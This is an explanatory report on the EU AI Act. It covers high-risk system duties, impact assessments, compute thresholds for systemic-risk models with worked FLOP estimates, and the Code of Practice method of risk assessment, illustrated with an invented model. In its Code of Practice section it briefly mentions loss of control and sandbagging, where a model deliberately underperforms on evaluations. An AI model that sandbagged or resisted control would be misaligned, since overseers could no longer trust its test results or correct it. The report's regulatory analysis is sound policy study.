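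However, with 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 8 points. If the measured gap stayed at 4 points, the company would need about 19,000 people in each group to bring the top of that interval down to 5. Article 9 does not specify how certain a provider has to be, so two companies could set the same threshold and both report meeting it on very different evidence.

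### Data, records and human oversight

Articles 10 to 15 add more specific requirements. Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where customers will use the system. For example, a tool the company developed with the CVs of Dutch office workers may not work well for Portuguese hospitals.

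Providers must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, but data protection law can make this difficult. To find out whether its tool rejects ethnic minorities more often, the CV company needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, which the law generally forbids it to process. Article 4a, added in 2026, allows the company to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The company must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be good enough. It must restrict access to the data, must not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

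Article 10 may require less of a company that builds on another company's model. If a provider develops a system without training a model, the data quality rules apply only to its testing data. A company that only writes instructions for a general-purpose model could argue that this exception covers it. It would then have to test for bias, but not examine the billions of words from which the model may have learned that bias.

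The technical documentation must show authorities how the system works and how it meets the requirements. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. The system must also log events automatically, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. For the CV tool, useful logs would include which version produced each score and whether a recruiter overrode that score. The provider and deployer generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. In some countries an applicant has years to bring a discrimination claim, so an employer would be wise to keep the logs longer if data protection law allows it.

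Human oversight means people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The CV company might show which parts of an application affected the score, or hide the score until the recruiter has read the CV. Hiding it would probably be the better safeguard, because a recruiter who sees a score of 23 first is likely to look for faults. But employers buy the tool to save time, and hiding the score would remove much of that saving. Article 14 leaves this choice largely to the provider.

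The last requirement is appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company has to declare the tool's accuracy in its instructions and protect the tool against manipulation, including the white-text trick.

### Conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must go through a conformity assessment, a procedure for establishing that the system meets the requirements. The table shows who carries out the assessment. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

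| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law requires, usually a notified body |

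Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, if a biometric system needs an outside assessment and is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, its manufacturer can do this only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

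Recruitment is in point 4, so the CV company assesses its own tool. It checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that its development process and plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database. The German testing organisation VDE notes that a substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change beforehand.

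Assessment by a notified body would cost more and take longer, and many of the tools that need assessing will come from small companies. Yet recruitment software can affect thousands of people who never chose to use it, and nobody outside the company has to test it before sale. The provider sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the result is good enough. Authorities can examine the evidence later, but whether they do will depend largely on whether they have a reason to look.

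### The employer's duties and the fundamental rights impact assessment

If the company sells its tool to a private parcel firm and a city council, both are deployers. They must follow the instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight and monitor how the tool performs. They must also tell job applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. An applicant who is significantly affected by a decision based on the score can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in it.

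Under Article 27, the council must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system from Annex III. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, this duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance (point 5 of the annex). Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. The parcel firm does not need an assessment, even if it receives ten times as many applications as the council.

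The council must describe how and for how long it will use the tool, which groups the tool could affect and what specific harm it could do to them. It must also explain who will oversee the tool and what the council will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, but must update the information when circumstances change. The council must send the results to the market surveillance authority. The 2026 amendments let it reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment.

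On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* says that the draft follows the structure of Article 27, that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to it, and that deployers will have to use the final version. An explanatory notice explains who must do an assessment, when to do it and how it relates to the provider's duties. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has invited deployers to try the draft on their own systems.

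A questionnaire helps an organisation consider the right subjects, but the organisation also needs a way to judge the answers. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) proposes a method for EU-funded researchers, which is not official guidance on the Act. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or an average across rights. The council therefore could not offset a high risk of discrimination against disabled applicants with good data protection. Two assessors could still disagree about whether a risk is medium or high.

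The Spanish consumer federation CECU criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025). The criticism of its scope is persuasive in recruitment, where an applicant suffers much the same harm from a biased private employer as from a biased council. It is reasonable to begin with public bodies because citizens often cannot go elsewhere, but many jobseekers have little choice either. Article 27 also requires the council only to notify the authority, not to wait for approval, so the value of the assessment depends on whether the council is willing to change its plans.

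### One model in four products

All these duties apply even if the CV company builds its tool on a model that another company trained. Suppose a developer licenses one general-purpose model, which can process text, images and sound, to four businesses.

One business wants to sell software that uses a general-purpose model to tell call centre managers which staff sound angry or anxious. The ban on reading employees' emotions rules this out, however accurate the software is. The CV company uses the same model to score applicants, so its tool is high-risk. A furniture shop uses it for a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries, and must make sure customers know they are talking to AI. A wholesaler uses it to sort invoices by supplier, which is minimal-risk.

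All four products use the same model, and its developer has separate duties for it. A product's tier can change even if the model doesn't. If the furniture shop let its chatbot decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the chatbot would become high-risk and would still need the notice.

In these examples, each business has chosen a use. With a general-purpose chatbot, the user chooses, and might ask for a recipe and later for a ranking of job applicants.

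### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance software company, says the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted it by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that national authorities are expected to follow them.

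Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system with many purposes is high-risk if its provider presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The system's intended purpose then includes those uses. This applies particularly where its abilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

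Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, including contracts and technical documents.

Three chatbots with the same abilities can be classified differently because of how their providers describe them. One provider advertises that its chatbot can "find your best candidate in seconds", while its terms prohibit use in recruitment. The advertisement overrides the exclusion, so the chatbot is high-risk. Another provider sells an assistant "for every task at work" and excludes no uses. Its chatbot is probably high-risk too, because anyone could foresee that employers would use it to compare applicants. A third provider states in its advertising, instructions and contracts that customers must not use the chatbot for recruitment or any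 other use in Annex III, and none of its examples suggests otherwise. Its chatbot is not high-risk, even though a recruiter could still paste in 40 CVs and ask for the best five.

Paragraph 12 therefore concerns what providers tell their customers. It does not require a provider to make the chatbot refuse, or to check whether customers respect the exclusion. The ban on fake intimate images is stricter because it requires adequate safeguards from any provider whose system can foreseeably produce them.

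### When a customer becomes the provider

If the third provider's customer ignores the exclusion, Article 25 may transfer the provider's duties to the customer. The transfer happens when someone changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. It also happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.

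A recruitment agency that turns the chatbot into a CV-scoring service would therefore need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The original company would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would normally have to cooperate by supplying documents, explaining known limitations and giving the agency technical access for testing. Under the 2026 amendments, failing to cooperate carries the same maximum fine as other breaches of the high-risk rules.

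However, the original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The same prohibition can keep a chatbot out of the high-risk tier and free its provider from having to help a customer who ignores it. The agency would then have to document a system whose inner workings it cannot examine. Article 25 separately requires suppliers of models or components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and help they will give, but it is unclear how far this binds a supplier that has prohibited the use.

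The position of an ordinary user is also uncertain. A builder with 12 employees who asks a chatbot to rank applicants for one job may, on a strict reading, have changed the chatbot's intended purpose. The building firm would then be the provider of a high-risk AI system, almost certainly without knowing it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and this is one of the cases they most need to cover.

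### Is the rule justified?

The argument for paragraph 12 is that a provider that profits from high-risk uses should not be able to leave its customers responsible for them. The provider knows much more about the system than a recruiter does and can test it once for thousands of customers. If one line in the terms of service were enough to escape the duties, hardly any general-purpose product would be classed as high-risk, even if its advertising relied heavily on recruitment or exam marking.

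The rule also has a basis in the Act, whose definition of intended purpose includes sales materials and statements. This basis is strong when the marketing promotes a high-risk use, but weaker when the provider only fails to exclude one. The definition refers to a use that the provider has specified, with its context and conditions, and a provider that mentions no particular use has arguably specified none. The Act also distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside that purpose. Paragraph 12 risks blurring this distinction because it uses what is foreseeable to determine what the provider intended.

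The Commission could reply that a use cannot be misuse if the provider has invited customers to use the system however they like. That is reasonable for an assistant "for every task at work", but less convincing for a chatbot released with a one-page description by a small developer that has never thought about recruitment.

A further, practical objection is that a chatbot whose intended purpose included every use in Annex III would need risk management for exam marking, credit scoring, asylum cases and much else. No provider could test all of these properly, since each involves different data, affected groups and definitions of error. Most providers would therefore have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses everywhere, and the main effect of paragraph 12 may be more consistent disclaimers. A careful employer would learn from these that the chatbot is unsuitable for choosing staff, but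 they would do little for applicants whose CVs a less careful employer pastes in anyway.

The Commission could strengthen the rule by expecting providers to take reasonable technical steps to enforce their exclusions, such as training a chatbot to decline to rank job applicants. A chatbot trained this way would sometimes refuse to help a jobseeker compare two versions of their own CV. But a provider that foresees a use well enough to prohibit it in its terms can usually do something to discourage it.

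## When a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models fills a gap in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Because the proposal regulated AI according to its intended purpose, a developer could have sold thousands of businesses access to a model without any duties for the model itself.

ChatGPT made this gap hard to ignore, because many companies began building products on the same few models. According to the European Parliament's research service, the final Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. A regulator can assess a model's capabilities without knowing how customers will use it, but those capabilities are a poor guide to how often harm will occur.

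### Two levels of duties

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four main duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of having their work used;
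- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of open-source models that publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on its use do not need a representative and are exempt from the first two duties. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, because a published model reveals little about its training data.

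The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret "open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to buy a separate licence. A provider also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website, alongside paid advertising.

The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives their providers four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Excluding these models from the exemption makes sense because publishing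 a model makes it easier to study but does not prevent misuse, and the provider cannot recall copies already downloaded.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread through the products that contain the model. High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The classification is therefore relative, so a model could eventually drop out of the category without becoming safer if its competitors improve.

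These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

### What counts as a general-purpose model

The first step is to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks, but gives no way to measure either. The European Commission therefore uses an indicative test, under which a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition. Developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters, which are the numbers the model learns during training.

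The test has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, while a smaller model can be general-purpose if it performs many different tasks well.

The duties also depend on the provider placing the model on the EU market. The Commission interprets this broadly to include using a model internally for work that is essential to a service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies therefore cannot assume that a model they never release is outside the Act. This matters because the leading companies do not release some of their most capable models.

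### Calculating training compute

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. For many language models, a provider can estimate the total with a simple approximation:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six.

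Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The company's smaller Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The larger model is almost four times above the line, while the smaller one reaches less than two thirds of it.

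A provider can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 50% of that speed. With 10,000 such chips, a company would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

The total must include the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the compute providers use to generate private training data, even for samples they throw away. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count. If a company uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run and another 1.5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, the model passes the 10^25 threshold during fine-tuning, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25.

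The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations in good faith could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25.

### Notification and the right to contest

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips long before training begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run. A company that commits in January to a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, even if it planned to release the model in the autumn. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life.

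The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, either because it lacks high-impact capabilities or because it poses no systemic risk for other reasons. For instance, a company might have used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a model that performs no better than models trained with far less compute. It could submit test results, or forecasts if training had not finished, along with details of the model's design and training data.

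The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the additional duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

Safeguards do not exempt a model from classification as a systemic risk. If a model contains a lot of information about dangerous pathogens, its provider cannot avoid the classification by training it to refuse questions about them. This is sensible, because Article 55 exists to make providers maintain such safeguards. If refusals were enough to avoid classification, the provider would no longer have a duty under that article to check that they worked.

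### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, types of input and output, test results and number of users.

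The additional duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold whose provider failed to notify it. In that case, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold, and the provider may be fined.

### Companies that modify a model

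The European Commission treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test for this is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Suppose a medical software company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on 10 billion tokens of clinical text. This takes about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.06% of the original training compute. The company would need more than 5 trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold. If it could not find or estimate the original training compute, the threshold would be a third of 10^25 FLOP, because the original model has systemic risk.

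A company that passes this limit becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission. It must comply with Article 55 for the modified model, but its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit.

The rule protects small companies from duties they could not realistically meet, but it measures the size of a change rather than its effect. Fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of the original compute can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. It can also make a model less reliable, as Bengio and colleagues describe in chatbots trained to be warmer. The original provider may have to consider such changes in its risk assessment, but it cannot test every version that others create.

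### Compute as a stand-in for risk

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that providers can apply it before a model exists. Tests of dangerous abilities require a model to test, and their results, unlike training compute, depend on the questions, instructions and tools the assessor chooses. Training compute is also somewhat related to what the law is meant to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, regards it as a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more compute tend to do better on standard tests.

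The threshold also mostly exempts small companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Anthropic's chief executive put its training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars, so a start-up is unlikely to train a model at that scale unintentionally.

A provider would find it hard to dispute the compute figure, because it knows how many chips it used and for how long. Outsiders find the figure much harder to determine. When companies published too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often had to infer compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also found 22 models that were probably below the threshold but that it could not confidently exclude.

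Those trials also show that compute is only a rough guide to capability. Based on its test scores, Llama 3 70B was estimated to have used 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP in training, about three times the real figure. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was 1.5 × 10^25, nearly twice the real figure. Both models are below the threshold, but their estimates were above it. Some of the difference is error in the method, but developers also learn over time to get more capability from the same compute.

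Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap. Suppose a company uses a model with 400 billion parameters to write a trillion tokens of private training data. It adds them to 9 trillion tokens from elsewhere and trains a model with 20 billion parameters:

Writing the data: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the small model: 6 × (20 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

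The total is 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the threshold. The compute used for the larger model does not count, even if the smaller model has learned many of the larger one's abilities. The Commission also excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. Read literally, this exclusion would let a provider reduce its total by publishing the data it generated.

Training compute also doesn't capture the gains some models make by using more compute when they answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives a result. With 30 billion parameters, it would use about 3 × 10^13 FLOP for a 500-token answer and 3 × 10^15 for a 50,000-token one. The extra compute can help it solve harder problems, but doesn't count as training compute. Training the model to reason does count, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, probably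 stayed below the threshold anyway.

The threshold can also be too strict, since it includes a model from 2023 that newer and cheaper models have overtaken. The Act deals with this error better than it deals with dangerous small models that fall below the threshold. A provider above the threshold has a strong incentive to contest the classification, but a provider below it does not have to notify anyone, so the Commission or the scientific panel must find the dangerous model itself.

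Some alternatives would measure capability more directly. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, proposes combining scores from tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, would find the weights that best capture the differences between models. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its combined score passed a level based on a reference model chosen by the authority.

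Test scores would identify an efficient small model that a compute threshold misses. However, a provider can calculate the score only after training, and could train a model to do well or badly on the chosen tests. General tests may also reveal little about a specific danger, such as skill at designing viruses. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* suggests considering how widely people use a model, because a bias that hardly matters in a rarely used model can affect millions of people through a popular one. Reach is useful for assessing that kind of harm, but less so for a biological attack, which may take only one user.

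Compute is therefore a defensible first filter, especially because providers can apply it early, but falling below the threshold is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### The protein model ESM3

Specialised models pose a more basic problem, because they may never reach the compute test for systemic risk. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a family of models that design proteins, in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. Given part of a protein's sequence or keywords for its function, ESM3 predicts the missing parts. This could help researchers develop vaccines, but it might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Anyone can download the smallest version, while the developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the larger ones only through its own service, with safety filters.

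Qureshi and colleagues pointed out in May 2026 that only a general-purpose model can legally have systemic risk, and that under the Commission's indicative test such a model should generate language, images or video. ESM3 generates proteins, and it resembles the Commission's examples of models outside the rules, such as those for weather or physical systems. Even if it counted as general-purpose, its training compute of about 10^24 FLOP would be well below the 10^25 threshold.

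The Commission could designate ESM3 as a systemic risk only if it qualified as a general-purpose model, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. Qureshi and colleagues see some room in the Act for it to qualify. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and broad self-supervised training should count as general, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters.

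They attribute 10^24 FLOP to this smallest version, which is probably a mistake. The approximation gives only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report. Their figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. The version that anyone can download may therefore fall below the 10^23 threshold as well, in which case the gap in the rules is wider than they suggest.

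Their evidence that ESM3 is dangerous is weaker than their legal argument. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that the model could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that no experiment has confirmed them. They also cite researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and considerable skill.

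The quickest remedy Qureshi and colleagues recommend is for the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3, preferably while revising its guidelines. The guidelines could, for example, cover models that perform many tasks within one field. This broader reading might also cover harmless scientific models, and it would invite a court challenge. They also propose amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take longer but would fit the problem better, because the danger of a protein model does not depend on whether it can also perform unrelated tasks. Neither change would recover the copies of ESM3 that people already have.

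### How many models are above the line

No reliable current count exists of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates meet this threshold, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. Its list ends with releases from mid-2025, so the number is now higher. None of the 33 is a biology model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

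This growth has led to pressure for a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany want one to reduce the burden on local companies. Epoch AI estimates training compute for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. A threshold at that level would have excluded both models on the list from the French company Mistral, along with GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B.

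The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) reported that an internal Commission note made a review of the threshold a priority for the year, but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens more models would probably pass the threshold within months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. It was still 10^25 in late November 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published a proposal to change it.

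Whether the compute threshold should rise depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it needs to rise as the leading companies use more compute. But if some abilities are dangerous however common they become, there is a reason to lower it, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. That would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models, but it could exclude older ones that could still help someone build a weapon.

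## How providers assess systemic risk under the EU Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but does not explain how. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives them a method. Its Safety and Security chapter is only for these providers, while its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. A provider that follows the Safety and Security chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests its model against that limit and reports the result to the AI Office.

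### Who wrote the chapter and who has signed it

The Commission appointed nine independent experts to lead the drafting, and they revised the chapter over nine months in response to comments from companies, civil society and other specialists. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Marta Ziosi, also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, so those reviews are not fully independent of the Code. The experts say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these duties, in a statement reproduced in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a page from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

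According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept it as an adequate way to show compliance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories are presumed to comply with the Act. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

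In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Meta refused to sign because it thinks the Code hinders innovation and Europe's approach to AI is mistaken, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

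Meta still has to comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it does. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, lists the alternatives as independent evaluations, extensive documentation and gap analyses, which compare a company's practices with the legal requirements. ALLAI expects non-signatories to face closer scrutiny. Meta has its own safety framework, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares with the Code's requirements. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Code also informs how the Commission judges the methods of companies that have not signed. Meta will therefore probably have to match much of the Code's substance, even if it rejects the wording.

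### Writing the framework

A provider starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which covers all its models with systemic risk. For each risk, the provider defines systemic risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability, and describes the safeguards it would need at each level. The provider sets these tiers itself, and they are unrelated to the Act's four risk tiers. It must also explain why it would consider the remaining risk acceptable, forecast when its models will reach the next tier, and state who in the company is responsible.

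The provider must adopt the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has passed or will pass the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting the framework.

An invented model called Tern, with invented figures, can show how the process works for cyberattacks. Tern's provider defines its tiers by how long a professional would need to complete a hacking task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the same measure in its template for companies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which has tiers at 8 and 40 hours. Tern's provider uses those two tiers and adds one at 160 hours.

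| Tier | The model completes half of the hacking tasks that take a professional | What the provider promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | Train the model to refuse clear requests for attacks, and monitor accounts for misuse |
| 2 | 40 hours | Also limit advanced hacking help to customers whose identity it has checked, and block suspicious activity as it happens |
| 3 | 160 hours | Do not release the model |

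The provider has also promised to release a Tier 2 model only if it expects the model to cause no more than five extra serious attacks on hospitals a year. Its earlier models reached Tier 1. The Code requires the provider to define at least one tier that the model has not reached, so that the provider plans its safeguards before it needs them.

### Identifying the risks

The provider must complete a full assessment at least once before placing the model on the market. It begins by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples from Samwald and colleagues include major accidents, damage to public mental health and the concentration of power.

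The provider then narrows the list to systemic risks. It considers what the model can do, how it tends to behave and the circumstances of its use, such as the tools it can operate and the number of users. A risk may be systemic if, for example, it could spread quickly, would be hard to reverse or would let a few people harm many.

Whatever the provider finds, it must assess four risks listed in Appendix 1.4:

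- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes attacks or accidents easier or more destructive;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

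For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one of Tern's scenarios, five criminals use the model to break into hospital networks, encrypt patient records and demand a ransom. Tern would need a separate scenario for an attack on a power grid, because a model that is good at breaking into office computers may be bad at attacking industrial equipment.

### Analysing each risk

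The analysis has five parts, and the provider can move back and forth between them. In one part, the provider gathers information that does not depend on the model, from sources such as incident databases, academic literature and expert interviews. Tern's provider learns that groups like the one in its scenario carry out about 20 serious attacks on hospitals a year.

The provider must also test the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The testers must give the model tools and instructions as good as those the relevant attackers would have, and reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

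Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the provider can already treat as safe, or the provider searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Tern's provider tests it on 50 hacking tasks that would each take a professional about 40 hours. Tern completes 14 of them, or 28%. An external evaluator then gives Tern better software tools and more time, and Tern completes 21 of the same tasks, or 42%.

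The next part is risk modelling, which traces the path from a capability to a harm. The criminals in the scenario have to choose a hospital, get into its network, spread through it and collect the money. Tern would help them get in and spread, but would make little difference to choosing the hospital or laundering the ransom. The provider uses this risk model to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It concludes that without new safeguards, Tern would raise the number of serious attacks from 20 to 60 a year.

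The Code does not require an estimate this precise. A provider may rate a risk as "moderate", or describe it as unlikely but high-impact. This is reasonable when the evidence is poor, but it means two providers can assess the same risk in ways that nobody can compare.

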